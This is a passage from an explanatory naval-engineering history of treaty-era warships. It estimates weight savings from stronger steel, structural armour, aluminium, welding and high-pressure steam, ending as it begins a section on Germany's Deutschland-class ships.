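| Weight of stiffeners (lb) | 477 | 477 | 477 | 706 |
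| Total saving | – | 19% | None | 10% |

So a steel 30 per cent stronger saves about 10 per cent in weight. This slightly understates the saving, since the extra stiffeners also carry some of the load. The same calculation gives a saving of about 7 per cent when D steel replaces the older high-tensile steel.

Water pressure bends a ship's bottom plating inwards between the frames. A plate's strength in bending grows with the square of its thickness, so steel that is 30 per cent stronger allows a plate only 12 per cent thinner, and that plate bulges almost 50 per cent more. Rust also removes the same thickness from any steel. If a quarter-inch plate includes a sixteenth of an inch to allow for rust, the stronger steel saves 17 per cent of the plate's weight in simple tension, instead of 23 per cent. Some plating in light cruisers and destroyers was already about as thin as it could be without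 denting in ordinary use.

### The American estimate

In 1929 a writer in the Proceedings of the U.S. Naval Institute, discussing the new German armoured ship, estimated that better steel could save "perhaps" 10 per cent of the metal weight of a 10,000-ton vessel, or 500 to 600 tons. It would also increase the cost considerably.

On cruiser B, the imaginary ship used earlier, saving 500 to 600 tons would raise the military load by 22 to 26 per cent. But the estimate covered machinery as well as the hull, and stronger steel was only part of it. The designer would also leave out unnecessary metal and reduce safety margins wherever the real stresses were known. Reducing the margins depends more on good calculation than on good steel, and it can go wrong, as it did on Mogami.

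Stronger steel alone would have saved much less. Cruiser B has about 3,500 tons of steel structure. Bending of the whole hull might determine the thickness of 30 to 40 per cent of it, though that range is a guess. D steel could then replace older high-tensile steel in 1,050 to 1,400 tons of structure. A 7 per cent saving on that is 75 to 100 tons, enough to raise the military load by 3 or 4 per cent. A navy replacing mild steel instead would save 105 to 140 tons.

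The American writer expected some further saving from better protection against rust, which would let designers reduce the extra thickness allowed for it. This would have helped most in thin plating, where the allowance made up a larger share of the total thickness.

### Armour that holds the ship together

In older warships, builders bolted the armour onto a hull that had its own plating and girders, so the armour added little structural strength. If the armour can carry some of the hull's loads, the designer can leave out part of the structure underneath.

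The US Navy saved weight by using special treatment steel (STS), a tough nickel-chromium armour, as structural material, so that one plate could do the work of two. According to NavWeaps, the navy's armoured decks before 1930 had one or two layers of STS on top of a layer of nickel steel. After 1930 the navy used STS freely in the hull amidships above the waterline, and as the foundation for thicker armour. STS had about twice the yield point of mild steel, but designers could not halve the thickness of the plating because it still had to resist buckling and stop bombs and shell fragments.

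Suppose a cruiser has an inch of armour over a half-inch structural deck, covering an area 300 feet long and 60 feet wide. If the armour can also serve as the structural deck, the builder can omit the half-inch deck and save 164 tons, or 7 per cent of cruiser B's military load. The gain in protection is slightly smaller than this suggests, because the half-inch deck also helped to stop shells.

The Royal Navy got some of the same benefit from D steel, which it used as light armour in plates up to 2 inches thick because it cost less than full armour. By NavWeaps' ratings, a shell could pierce D steel at about 90 per cent of the speed it needed against STS of the same thickness, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary high-tensile steel and 80 per cent for mild steel. The heaviest side armour was harder to use as structure because builders could not drill or weld its very hard face, which broke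 up shells, without weakening it.

In October 1921, a month before the Washington conference opened, Japan's naval staff approved an experimental light cruiser, Yubari, proposed by the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga. He wanted nearly the speed and armament of Japan's standard 5,500-ton cruisers in a ship that weighed less than 60 per cent as much.

Yubari had an armour belt on each side, 1½ inches thick, 190 feet long and over 13 feet high. According to Navypedia, each belt sloped at 10 degrees, some distance inside the outer skin, and was fastened directly to the frames. It ran from the double bottom up to the armoured deck. The two belts weighed about 140 tons. Because they carried part of the bending load, Hiraga could leave out the usual plating behind the armour and some of the lengthwise girders.

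The hull took 31 per cent of Yubari's weight, compared with about 38 per cent in the Sendai class, the latest of the 5,500-ton ships. Part of this difference arose because some steel previously counted as hull was now counted as armour. Yubari's 343 tons of armour were about 10 per cent of its weight, compared with about 3 per cent in the Sendais, so hull and armour together made up roughly 41 per cent in both designs. Yubari therefore had three times the share of armour without a larger combined share. Its smaller size partly explains this, since a shorter hull bends less and needs proportionately less steel.

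Yubari was also 419 tons over its design weight of 3,141 tons, for reasons nobody has explained. This excess was larger than the roughly 240 tons saved by reducing the hull from 38 to 31 per cent of the ship's weight. The overweight ship reached 34.8 knots instead of the planned 35.5, and its range was 3,310 miles instead of 5,000. In 1934 the navy reinforced the girders and added ballast.

Hiraga used the same methods in the larger cruisers Furutaka and Kako, which carried six 7.9-inch guns. These ships also had a flush deck, running from bow to stern without a step, so their main lengthwise members were continuous. Kako was more than 900 tons overweight. It floated so low that the crew had to close the lowest portholes at sea, and part of the armour belt that should have been above water was submerged. Overruns like this make the percentages in Hiraga's designs a poor guide to what the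 finished ships saved. But an ordinary hull might have been heavier still, so the overruns don't prove that structural armour was a mistake.

### Aluminium

Aluminium weighs just over a third as much as steel. Duralumin, its strongest common alloy, has a yield point of 25,000 to 38,000 pounds per square inch in sheet form, not far below that of mild steel. But its stiffness is only 10 million pounds per square inch, a third of steel's, and no aluminium alloy is stiffer. These figures come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Its Increasing Importance* (1928), an article on aluminium in American warships.

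How much weight aluminium saves depends on what the part has to do.

| What the aluminium part must match | Thickness (steel = 1) | Weight (steel = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The same dimensions | 1.0 | 35 |
| The strength of mild steel in tension | 1.05–1.6 | 36–55 |
| The bending stiffness or buckling load of a flat plate | 1.44 | 50 |
| The stretch of a steel deck under the same pull | 3.0 | 104 |

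The second and third rows show why aluminium was attractive for cabinets, doors and light partitions. According to the article, engineers aimed to save about 60 per cent of the weight of steel parts, with the same margin of safety, by using deeper sections and better bracing. The last row shows why there was little to gain from aluminium in a main deck. For the hull to bend no more than it would with a steel deck, the aluminium plates would have to be three times as thick as steel ones and would weigh slightly more.

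Aluminium's low stiffness can help in a deckhouse. When the hull bends, a long deckhouse attached to it has to stretch too, and an aluminium wall takes on only a third of the stress that a steel one would. Saving weight high up also makes the ship more stable. In the 1920s, though, the risk of corrosion was a strong argument against using aluminium anywhere exposed to spray.

The treaty prompted American naval interest in aluminium, according to the article. By 1928 the US Navy had approved it for uses where failure would not endanger the ship or injure anyone. These included electrical boxes, ventilation covers, bedplates for pumps and motors, furniture, shelving, light partitions and the canopies of motor boats. The navy prohibited it anywhere the ship's strength or watertightness might depend on it.

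Britain also used aluminium in its first treaty cruisers. Time magazine reported that the Kent-class cruiser Suffolk had thousands of parts made of aluminium instead of the usual heavier metal. Neither Time nor the American article gives the tonnage saved on any ship. Cruiser B has about 1,500 tons of hull fittings. If builders had replaced 10 to 20 per cent of that weight with aluminium parts 50 to 60 per cent lighter, they would have saved roughly 75 to 180 tons. The share replaced is a guess, and the upper end assumes a very determined effort.

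Salt water was the main obstacle. Corrosion in Duralumin could spread between the crystals of the metal and weaken it badly before much showed on the surface. Contact with brass or copper made it worse, because the two metals and the salt water formed a kind of battery. Contact with damp wood was almost as bad, and had already ruined some canopy hoods. Crews had to give aluminium several coats of varnish, insulate it from other metals and keep inspecting it. A chemical treatment that thickened the protective oxide worked well on aircraft parts but cost too much for general use on ships. In 1928 an American company had a promising new method of covering Duralumin with a thin skin of pure aluminium, which resists corrosion much better.

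### Silumin and Elektron

Engine builders could use light alloys more freely than hull designers could, because an engine's casing stays mostly dry and needs stiffness more than great strength. By 1928 a manufacturer had cast a 3,800-pound aluminium foundation for a yacht's diesel engine.

German manufacturers were using two light alloys that interested the Americans, probably in the diesels of the Deutschland class among other things. One of them, Silumin, is aluminium with about 11 per cent silicon, which makes the molten metal flow easily into thin, complicated moulds. The castings resist salt water well. In 1929 a U.S. Naval Institute writer judged Silumin no stronger than alloys available in Britain and the United States. The US Navy had its own version with 5 per cent silicon, and had dropped one with 13 per cent because its quality was inconsistent.

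Elektron is about 90 per cent magnesium, usually with some zinc and aluminium, and is roughly a third lighter than aluminium. It is also less stiff, but a flat Elektron wall thick enough to match the stiffness of a steel one weighs only about 38 per cent as much, compared with 50 per cent for aluminium. That made it very attractive for engine casings. But magnesium could disintegrate in damp, salty air unless it had a thoroughly effective coating, and American trials with aircraft pistons had gone badly. The writer thought German chemists might have solved this but wanted to see the alloy last in service first.

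Aircraft engines already weighed less than 1.5 pounds per horsepower, which showed how light builders could make an engine if they accepted the cost. But a ship's engine has to run for far longer and close to salt water, so this figure is weak evidence of what a navy could safely achieve.

### Why the savings did not simply add up

The best materials were also the hardest to weld. Brown calls D steel and aluminium "almost impossible to weld at the time".

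Carbon caused part of the trouble with welding steel. As a weld cools, the cold plate on either side draws the heat away quickly, which makes the steel beside the weld hard and brittle. The effect is stronger in steel with more carbon and manganese. The Admiralty allowed up to 0.30 per cent carbon in D steel, while the US Navy's high-tensile specification gave 0.18 per cent. By a later rule of thumb, engineers add a sixth of the manganese content to the carbon content, and expect trouble above about 0.45 unless they heat the plates first. D steel with 1.3 per cent manganese could reach 0.52. The American steel would come to 0.42, or slightly more with its vanadium included.

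This may help account for the unexplained failures that worried Lillicrap and the cracks in Mogami's welded DS hull. Impure steel is a less likely cause of Mogami's cracks, because *Japanese Research and Development* reports that Japan's pre-war steels were low in phosphorus and sulphur, the impurities that most often make steel crack.

Duralumin gets its strength from heat treatment, which welding undoes. A softened part loses about half its strength and much of its resistance to corrosion, so a welder would have to heat-treat the whole piece again. According to the 1928 U.S. Naval Institute article, yards could weld pure aluminium and a weaker manganese alloy with a gas flame, so Brown's phrase is too strong for those. But nobody could satisfactorily weld aluminium to steel. Builders had to join the two with rivets or bolts, and had to heat-treat Duralumin rivets less than an hour before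 using them.

The deck plate shows how much weight this conflict added. The figures below include the plate's joints and stiffeners, including the lighter welded stiffener from the previous section.

| Deck plate with joints and stiffeners | Weight (lb) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mild steel, riveted | 2,771 | – |
| Mild steel, welded | 2,412 | 13% |
| 30% stronger steel, riveted | 2,476 | 11% |
| 30% stronger steel, welded | 2,117 | 24% |

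A cautious yard in the early 1930s could save 13 per cent or 11 per cent on any given plate, but could not combine the two savings, because it did not weld high-tensile steel. Arethusa and the rebuilt Mogami both had riveted high-tensile steel amidships and some welding elsewhere. Adding the separate estimates for welding and stronger steel therefore overstates the total saving. The American writer of 1929 thought welding could save 800 tons on a 10,000-ton ship, partly by replacing heavy castings in the machinery. Adding the 500 to 600 tons for better steel and finer design gives 1,300 to 1,400 tons, which no yard could have saved with the steels and welding methods of the time.

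A more realistic estimate for cruiser B starts with 1,200 tons of riveted D steel, which saves about 80 tons compared with the older high-tensile steel. Welding the other 2,300 tons of structure saves 230 more at Seagull's rate. Aluminium fittings replace different parts, so they save another 75 to 180 tons. The total saving is 385 to 490 tons, which would raise the military load by 17 to 21 per cent and make each treaty ton worth about 1.13 to 1.16 old tons. Welding the D steel as well would have saved about 110 tons more. An armoured deck that doubled as structure could also save more, but it would remove some of the plating that D steel was supposed to lighten.

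Steelmakers solved the welding problem too late for the treaties. Germany, which welded more boldly than Britain, introduced St 52 in 1935. According to NavWeaps, it had a slightly lower tensile strength than the steel it replaced but was better in every other respect. NavWeaps still attributes the damage to the battleship Bismarck's stern in 1941 to brittle welds. British submarine builders had no strong steel that they could weld reliably until S quality arrived in 1943. In Japan, the Kure Naval Arsenal and the Yawata Iron Works eventually produced a strong, weldable steel with no more than 0.20 per cent carbon, and yards welded it into submarines without defects.

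## Did high-pressure steam make warship machinery lighter?

Machinery was the heaviest weight group in a treaty cruiser after the hull, and it shrank more than the hull did. By the 1940s a British cruiser got nearly twice as much horsepower from a ton of engines and boilers as one designed during the First World War.

High-pressure steam was only a small part of the reason warship machinery became lighter. Britain made most of its weight savings with steam at no more than 400 pounds per square inch, mainly through better boilers. The United States went to about 600 pounds and Germany to more than 1,000. The clearest gain from these higher pressures was lower fuel consumption, but the treaties did not count fuel toward a ship's tonnage.

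### From the boiler to the propeller

In a naval boiler of the period, an oil fire heats water inside hundreds of narrow tubes, and the steam collects in a large cylinder above them called the steam drum. This steam is "saturated", meaning it is at the boiling point for its pressure, so the slightest cooling turns some of it back into water. It then passes through the superheater, a second bank of tubes in the hot gases, which makes it much hotter.

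The steam then expands through two turbines, one after the other, and pushes on their rows of blades. Turbines work best at high speed and propellers at low speed, so a reduction gear connects them, with small toothed wheels on the turbine shafts driving a much larger one on the propeller shaft. In a Kent-class cruiser the high-pressure turbine made 3,000 turns a minute and the propeller about 300. The used steam goes to the condenser, where cold sea water running through tubes turns it back into water and leaves a near-vacuum. Pumps return the condensed water to the boiler.

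Most of the heat in the steam goes into boiling the water, and most of that heat ends up in the sea. The turbine can use only the energy released as the steam expands from boiler pressure to the near-vacuum in the condenser. Steam that starts at a higher pressure expands further and does more work. Hotter steam carries more energy per pound and stays dry for longer, which protects the turbine blades from water droplets.

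*A Marine Installation Employing High Pressure Steam*, an Admiralty article on the Clyde steamer King George V, explains why engineers of the 1920s turned to higher steam pressure. They could not make the exhaust much colder without adding weight and bulk, and the available metals limited how hot the steam could be, so raising the pressure was the only option left.

The table shows the effect in a perfect turbine, calculated from standard steam tables assuming a good condenser vacuum. The 300-psi plant common around 1930 is set to 100.

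| Steam at the boiler | Example | Steam needed for the same power | Fuel needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 lb, saturated | British ships, 1922 | 120 | 108 |
| 300 lb, 625°F | British ships, 1928 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 lb, 700°F | Large British ships, 1939 | 93 | 95 |
| 500 lb, 750°F | Acheron, 1931 | 88 | 92 |
| 600 lb, 850°F | American destroyers, late 1930s | 81 | 88 |
| 1,100 lb, 930°F | A German Narvik-class destroyer | 74 | 82 |

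Fuel consumption falls more slowly than steam consumption because each pound of hotter steam takes more heat to make. Turbine and condenser size depends mainly on how much steam passes through them, while boiler size depends mainly on heat. Going from 300 to 600 pounds per square inch could therefore shrink the turbines by up to 19 per cent, but the boilers by only about 12 per cent.

Part of that saving goes back into thicker metal. The wall of a drum must have a thickness of about

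t = p × r / σ,

where p is the pressure, r the drum's radius and σ the stress that the steel can safely bear. With a drum 50 inches across and a safe stress of 12,000 pounds per square inch, steam at 300 pounds needs a wall five-eighths of an inch thick, and steam at 600 pounds needs an inch and a quarter. The shell's weight roughly doubles, from about 340 to 690 pounds for each foot of length.

High pressure saves space in the steam pipes but hardly any weight. At double the pressure, steam takes up half the room, so the pipe needs only half the cross-section, but its wall has to be thicker in proportion to its width. As a result, a foot of pipe carrying the same flow weighs about the same as before. At higher temperatures the steel is weaker, so the pipe has to be heavier.

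### The British figures

The best record of what British engineers achieved is *Marine Engineering in the Royal Navy* (Kingcome, 1949), by the navy's former engineer-in-chief. It compares the original machinery of the Queen Elizabeth class battleships, designed in 1914, with the machinery that replaced it in a refit completed in 1940. Both plants delivered 80,000 shaft horsepower.

| Queen Elizabeth class | Original design | Refit, 1940 | Change |
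|---|---|---|---|
| Main engines and boilers (tons) | 3,080 | 1,570 | −49% |
| Floor space (square feet) | 13,150 | 8,610 | −35% |
| Steam per shp per hour at full power (lb) | 12.8 | 9.4 | −27% |

He also gave the horsepower per ton of main engines and boilers for other types of ship. The last column inverts his figures to give specific machinery weight, again for main engines and boilers only.

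| Ship | shp per ton | lb per shp |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, original | 26 | 86 |
| Hood (battlecruiser, completed 1920) | 34 | 66 |
| Queen Elizabeth, refitted | 51 | 44 |
| Modern big ship | 60 | 37 |
| Hawkins (large cruiser) | 39 | 57 |
| D class (small cruiser) | 48 | 47 |
| Modern cruiser | 75 | 30 |
| V class (destroyer) | 77 | 29 |
| Modern destroyer | 95 | 24 |

A Kent-class cruiser had 80,000 shp. Engines and boilers of that power would weigh 1,667 tons at the D class's rate and 1,067 tons at the modern rate. The 600 tons saved is about a quarter of the military load of the imaginary cruiser B, and considerably more than yards could save by welding its hull or using stronger steel. But the modern rate is from the 1940s, so a cruiser designed in 1930 would have had only part of the benefit. Destroyers improved least, by less than a quarter, probably because their designers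 had already left very little margin.

The figures for the Queen Elizabeths let us estimate how much of the saving came from the steam itself. Their new machinery probably ran at about 400 pounds per square inch and 700°F, like that of other large British ships at the time, while the old machinery used saturated steam. If the old pressure was 220 pounds, the table of perfect turbines gives a fall of 23 per cent in the steam needed and 12 per cent in the heat. The plant would have lost about 710 tons if its weight had fallen in proportion to the steam, and about 370 tons if it had fallen in proportion to the heat. The actual saving was 1,510 tons. Pressure and temperature therefore account for between a quarter and a half of it, probably nearer a quarter, because the estimate ignores the thicker metal that higher pressure requires.

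Kingcome credited boilers with most of the navy's savings. Many narrow tubes expose more surface to the fire than a few wide ones of the same total weight. The battlecruiser Tiger had 39 coal-fired boilers with large tubes to produce 108,000 shp, while Hood produced 144,000 shp with 24 oil-fired boilers with small tubes. The navy's fuel station at Haslar then developed bigger oil sprayers, raising the output of the largest from 900 pounds an hour to about a ton, which let designers fit fewer and larger boilers.

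They also fired each boiler harder. The boilers in the battleship Nelson, the first big ship built after the war, burned 1.18 pounds of oil an hour for each square foot of steam-generating tube surface. Those in a modern capital ship with air preheaters, which use waste heat to warm the air going to the fire, burned 1.6 pounds. Boiler efficiency also rose, from 73 to 80 per cent. As a result, the modern boiler evaporated 1.74 pounds of water an hour for every pound of its own weight, compared with 0.92 in Nelson.

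Firing a boiler harder can damage it, because water may not circulate fast enough to keep the tubes cool. An Admiralty paper from the mid-1930s, *Recent Developments in the Design of Machinery for Destroyers*, describes a simple partition inside the steam drum that improved the flow. With it, engineers ran a boiler in an F-class destroyer for long periods at about 50 per cent above its normal full rate without damage.

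Gearing had brought its largest gains just before the treaties. In the original Queen Elizabeths, the turbines drove the propellers directly, so the turbines turned too slowly and the propellers too fast. Raper, in *Some Reflections on the History of Steam Turbines in the Royal Navy*, quotes Sir Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the navy's chief constructor in 1919, who credited gears with raising propeller efficiency from 40 to 60 per cent. At those efficiencies, a ship needs a third less shaft power for the same thrust. Kingcome's horsepower-per-ton figures leave out this saving, so they understate how much the geared refit improved on the original.

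Gears and turbines improved more slowly during the treaty years. Each turbine set in a Kent weighed about 44 tons, while a set of the same power in a modern cruiser weighed 35 tons. The weight of each set's gears and their case fell from 29 tons to 23, partly because a new tooth shape could carry more load, which allowed narrower gears. A cruiser with four sets saved about 60 tons on turbines and gears together.

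The rest of the saving came in small amounts from across the engine room. In destroyers, which still used steam at 300 pounds per square inch, the new gears saved about 8 tons a ship. Replacing piston pumps with rotary ones in the feed system, which returns water to the boilers, saved another 6.3 tons and halved that system's weight. Some attempts to save weight failed. The navy tried solid forged boiler drums in the E class, but makers could not machine them accurately enough, and in Exmouth the boiler with ordinary riveted drums was slightly lighter.

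Savings in length could be worth more than savings in weight. The G-class destroyers had machinery spaces 117 feet 9 inches long, about 8 feet shorter than those of the previous class. This allowed a shorter, lighter ship, which in turn needed only 34,000 shp instead of 36,000.

Kingcome gave the curved boiler tube as an example of how far the navy went to save weight. The navy adopted this shape so that ships could carry fewer spare tubes, because spares counted towards standard displacement.

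### Same steam, different turbines

British engineers later came close to directly testing how much steam conditions could reduce a turbine's weight. Cowlin and Veitch, in *Recent Developments in British Naval Main Propulsion Steam Turbines*, describe three sets of turbines for the Daring class, destroyers under construction in 1944. The engineers designed all three for the same power and steam conditions, about 550 pounds per square inch and 825°F. The table gives the weight of the turbines alone, without gears or boilers.

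| Turbines | Steam at full power | lb per shp |
|---|---|---|
| Battle class | 350 lb, 650°F | 4.83 |
| Weapon class | 350 lb, 750°F | 4.74 |
| Daring, first design | 550 lb, 825°F | 3.4 |
| Daring, second design | 550 lb, 825°F | 3.7 |
| Daring, third design | 550 lb, 825°F | 2.45 |

Turbine weight per horsepower halved between the Battle class and the third Daring design. But the first Daring design used the same steam conditions as the third and weighed 39 per cent more. The third was lighter mainly because its rotors were machined from solid alloy steel and could spin faster. Steam was also not the only change between the Battle class and the first Daring design. The Darings had double-reduction gears, which bring the speed down in two stages and so let the turbine run faster. The Weapon class used steam 100°F hotter than the Battle class at the same pressure, and turbine weight fell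 by only 2 per cent, though the ships differed in other ways too.

Turbines were also a small part of the plant. After the war, engineers on an Admiralty-commissioned study of still higher steam conditions compared how far a ship could go on a fixed total weight of machinery and fuel. They found that boilers and steam pipes set the limit, because they grew too heavy above a certain pressure. For merchant ships, Ireland, Semar and Mochel (1951), in *Higher Steam Conditions for Ships' Machinery*, expected "only minor weight savings, if any" from higher steam conditions. The plants they studied started from higher pressures than those of the treaty navies, so their result applies only partly to treaty warships.

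Raising steam pressure from 300 to 600 pounds per square inch could have saved an 80,000-shp cruiser at most about 165 tons. Engines and boilers weigh 1,067 tons at the modern British rate, and boilers are perhaps half of that. The higher pressure would take about 65 tons off the boilers and 100 off the rest, before allowing for the added weight of thicker drums and stronger pipes. This would raise cruiser B's military load by at most 7 per cent, though half as much seems more likely.

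### Acheron

The Royal Navy was the first of the three navies to try high-pressure steam in a destroyer. Acheron, completed in 1931, used steam at 500 pounds per square inch and 750°F, while its sister ships used 300 pounds per square inch and 625°F. On trials, Acheron burned 0.608 pounds of oil per shaft horsepower per hour for all purposes, compared with 0.81 pounds for its sisters.

This is a saving of 25 per cent, three times what the table of perfect turbines gives for the change in steam. The rest presumably came from other differences in the machinery, such as the larger number of turbines. The designers of the King George V experiment of 1926 also made several changes at once, raising the pressure to 550 pounds and adding air preheaters and special feed heaters. According to the Admiralty article, the effects of these changes unfortunately could not be separated, and it was doubtful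 whether the better economy would make up for the added weight and cost.

In February 1934 an MP asked whether foreign navies were developing lighter high-pressure machinery. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, replied that nothing of outstanding importance had come to notice. Pressed on whether Britain was still ahead, he pointed to Acheron, the destroyer with 500-pound steam pressure, which he said had used less fuel at full power than any earlier warship, but he made no claim about its weight (Hansard, 1934). Using a quarter less fuel at full power should in principle allow smaller boilers, but Kingcome gives no machinery weight for Acheron to show whether it did.

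By then Acheron was already in trouble because her high-pressure turbines kept failing, though her boilers were fairly satisfactory. According to Raper, the turbines could not stand the sudden change in temperature when the ship slowed from high power. The navy had no way to test such turbines ashore, and had sent Acheron to the Mediterranean on ordinary duties with the rest of the flotilla. The financial crisis then left no money for changes. Ingram and Peile (1951), in *Boiler and Turbine Testing*, call the ship a "lame duck" and think that proper testing, preferably ashore, would have found and cured the faults.

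The Admiralty paper on destroyers was milder at the time, finding no inherent disadvantage in the higher pressure apart from more complicated piping, extra loss of feed water and more work for the crew. But in 1935, with a large building programme ahead, the navy decided to take no risks. By 1939 its big ships used steam at 400 pounds per square inch and 700°F, and its destroyers 300 pounds and 650°F. Power stations on land had already averaged 400 pounds and 750°F in 1935, and the most advanced had reached 1,800 pounds.

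### The American change

The US Navy went to the firms that built those power stations. For a first group of destroyers, it asked for machinery that could deliver either 42,000 shp with steam at 620°F or 52,000 shp at 825°F, at almost the same pressure. This let it postpone the decision on future policy until 1938, when most of the early faults had been fixed in service. The next destroyers, the Somers class, were designed to the 1930 treaty's limit of 1,850 tons and had 52,000 shp and boilers for 600 psi and 850°F, according to the Destroyer History Foundation.

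Harold Bowen, who headed the navy's Bureau of Engineering from 1935 to 1939, did the most to bring about the change. He emphasised range more than weight, because he expected a war across the Pacific and wanted ships that could steam further without refuelling. His memoir, *Ships, Machinery and Mossback* (Bowen 1954), presents the change as a fight against officers who resisted new inventions, and most later historians followed that account. *Time* reported the navy's claims of up to 35 per cent less fuel, up to 1,000 miles more range and room for more armament. In a perfect turbine, going from 300 to 600 pounds per square inch with the higher temperature saves only 12 per cent of the fuel, so a saving near 35 per cent must have included many other improvements.

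Pitrof (2024), in *Too Far on a Whim*, uses the navy's archives to dispute Bowen's account. According to The National Interest's *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* (2024), a review of that book, range improved only about two-thirds as much as Bowen had forecast. He had based his forecast on power stations and merchant ships, which run steadily at an economical rate. Warships in a combat zone travel faster, change speed suddenly and keep spare boilers lit in case of damage, all of which burns more fuel.

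Pitrof also argues that Bowen pressed for high-pressure steam in new classes before results were in from the earlier ones, and proposed pressures as high as 1,200 pounds per square inch for battleships. The navy's General Board reviewed the matter in late 1938 and concluded that the department had "gone too far on a whim to walk back on a hunch". An earlier thesis, *Adapting to Innovation*, found that the new turbines were hard to make and caused severe bottlenecks in wartime destroyer production. The dissertation *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch* also describes problems with training crews.

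This criticism is convincing about the costs and about how far the forecasts missed, but it does not show that the machinery was worse than what it replaced. When the British and American fleets began to operate together in 1942, the Admiralty received reports from all over the world that British ships had much poorer endurance, and British officers had no reason to flatter Bowen. Kingcome, too, thought war experience had fully justified the American choice.

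But he credited its success mostly to the double-reduction gears. British builders had tried such gears in merchant ships after 1918, found them unreliable and dropped them, while American builders fixed the faults. American turbines could therefore be small and fast, and some of what Bowen's supporters credited to steam pressure was due to the gears.

### German pressures

Germany went furthest with high-pressure steam, and its first aim was to save weight. NavWeaps lists the benefits the navy expected, starting with lighter machinery that would free tonnage for other uses, then more compact machinery, lower fuel consumption and faster changes of speed. The new plants were to work at 60 to 125 atmospheres (about 900 to 1,800 pounds per square inch) and at up to 475°C (887°F). Some had Benson boilers, in which pumps force the water through the tubes.

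At those pressures the boilers held very little water, so a small error in the supply of water, air or fuel quickly did damage. Engineers could not react fast enough by hand, so the plants needed automatic controls. The boilers also needed very pure water, which meant more equipment to remove air and salt. These systems added pumps, valves and pipes, and the longer pipes gave air and salt more places to leak in. The turbines hardly changed. The added equipment used up some of the weight and space the navy had hoped to save.

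After the war Britain examined a Narvik-class destroyer that used steam at 1,100 pounds per square inch and 930°F. Its machinery spaces were very crowded, yet longer than those of the equivalent British destroyer. It also used more steam. Kingcome suspected that the Germans had chosen such a high pressure to make the steam pipes narrower.

German liners with similar plants did no better on fuel. Ireland and colleagues' figures show that Potsdam, with the highest pressure in service at 1,320 pounds per square inch, burned 0.67 pounds of oil per shp per hour, and Pretoria, at 1,135 pounds, burned 0.68. Gneisenau and Scharnhorst, at 735 pounds, each burned 0.638. All four rates were higher than Acheron's on trials at 500 pounds, though a liner's rate isn't strictly comparable with a destroyer's. Ireland and colleagues blame the rest of the plant, which was not designed to make full use of the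 better steam.

The German navy had almost no facilities for testing the machinery ashore. It put early plants into merchant ships, including some of these liners, but the results came too late to influence the first warships. Crews had to find the faults at sea, while the fleet was growing so fast that trained engineers kept moving on to new ships. The destroyers and torpedo boats were very unreliable, the heavy cruisers did better, and the battleships did best.

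Bismarck and Tirpitz owed part of their reliability to extra machinery weight. Their designers had first planned an electric drive, and when they dropped it, they used the weight and space reserved for it to build much stronger steam plants. Germany's diesel ships were more dependable than any of these steam-powered ships, but diesels gave less power for their weight.

### Full power or cruising speed

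Warships need economy at two very different speeds. A ship that makes 30 knots at full power needs, by the cube rule, only 30 per cent of that power at 20 knots and less than 4 per cent at 10. Most warships spend nearly all their lives at the lower speeds. Cowlin and Veitch put the time some ships spend at full power as low as 5 per cent.

A turbine cannot be most efficient at both cruising speed and full power. The blades take the most energy from the steam when they move at a certain fraction of its speed, about half in the simplest type. At cruising speed the propeller and turbine turn more slowly, but the steam leaves the nozzles almost as fast as it does at full power, so it passes the blades with much of its energy unused. The designer can choose blades and nozzles that suit lower powers, but the turbine will then use more steam at full power.

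The steam needed at full power also determines how big the boilers have to be. Kingcome says British designers designed for the best efficiency at full power because the Washington treaty made weight so important. Designing for the best efficiency at a lower power would have given better economy overall, but the machinery would have been somewhat heavier and bulkier.

The treaty encouraged this choice because standard displacement included machinery but not fuel. Suppose a designer could tune a cruiser's turbines for lower speeds, so that they used 5 per cent more steam at full power and 10 per cent less when cruising. These percentages are invented but plausible. If the boilers weighed about 530 tons, they would have to grow by some 27 tons, all of which would count towards standard displacement. With 3,300 tons of oil on board, as in a Kent, the saving at cruising speed would be worth 330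 tons of oil, but it would not reduce standard displacement.

Designers tried to recover some of the loss. The E and F classes of destroyers had separate small turbines for cruising, with clutches to disconnect them at high speed. These worked but were too complicated, and the G class replaced them with groups of nozzles in the main turbine that the crew could open or shut. Engine-room crews tended to leave more nozzles open than they needed, which wasted steam. Even machinery designed for full power was far more efficient at low speed than that of 1914. According to Ingram and Peile, the refitted Queen Elizabeths could steam three times as far at 10 knots as they could before the refit.

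After the tonnage limits ended, the Admiralty changed its requirements. In its 1944 specification for the Daring class, it asked for high efficiency at all powers, especially between 20 and 40 per cent of full power, and expected the ships to need full power for no more than 2,000 hours over their lifetimes. The third Daring design used 10 per cent less steam per horsepower than the Battle class at full power and 26 per cent less at one-fifth power.

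## How did the Deutschland class carry 11-inch guns on a nominal 10,000 tons?

Germany combined welding, light alloys and diesel engines in three armoured ships, Deutschland, Admiral Scheer and Admiral Graf Spee, which entered service between 1933 and 1936. Each carried six 11-inch guns, and Germany declared each ship's displacement as 10,000 tons. The British press called them pocket battleships.

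The ships could carry 11-inch guns mainly because the designers accepted a speed of 26 knots, well below that of a treaty cruiser, and because the ships weighed 600 to 2,340 tons more than Germany declared. Welding, better steel and light alloys together saved about 550 tons. The diesel engines were probably heavier than a steam plant of the same power, but they gave the ships a very long range, and the fuel did not count toward standard displacement.

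### A battleship's replacement

The Treaty of Versailles let Germany keep six old battleships in service and replace each one after twenty years with a ship of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected this limit to produce slow coast-defence ships. German designers began studies in 1920, and their early sketches included a 22-knot ship with four 15-inch guns and a 32-knot cruiser with eight 8-inch guns. The navy chose a design between the two. It preferred 11-inch guns to 12-inch ones partly to avoid provoking the Allies.

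The yard at Kiel laid down the first ship in February 1929 under the name Ersatz Preussen ("replacement for Preussen"). Most of the figures below come from Navypedia, which puts Graf Spee's standard displacement at 12,100 tons. The table instead uses 12,340 tons, which other reference works give.

| | Deutschland | Admiral Scheer | Admiral Graf Spee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered service | April 1933 | November 1934 | January 1936 |
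| Standard displacement (tons) | 10,600 | 11,550 | 12,340 |
| Full load (tons) | 14,290 | 15,180 | 16,020 |
| Fuel oil (tons) | 2,710 | 2,370 | 2,460 |
| Range at 20 knots (nautical miles) | 10,000 | 9,100 | 8,900 |

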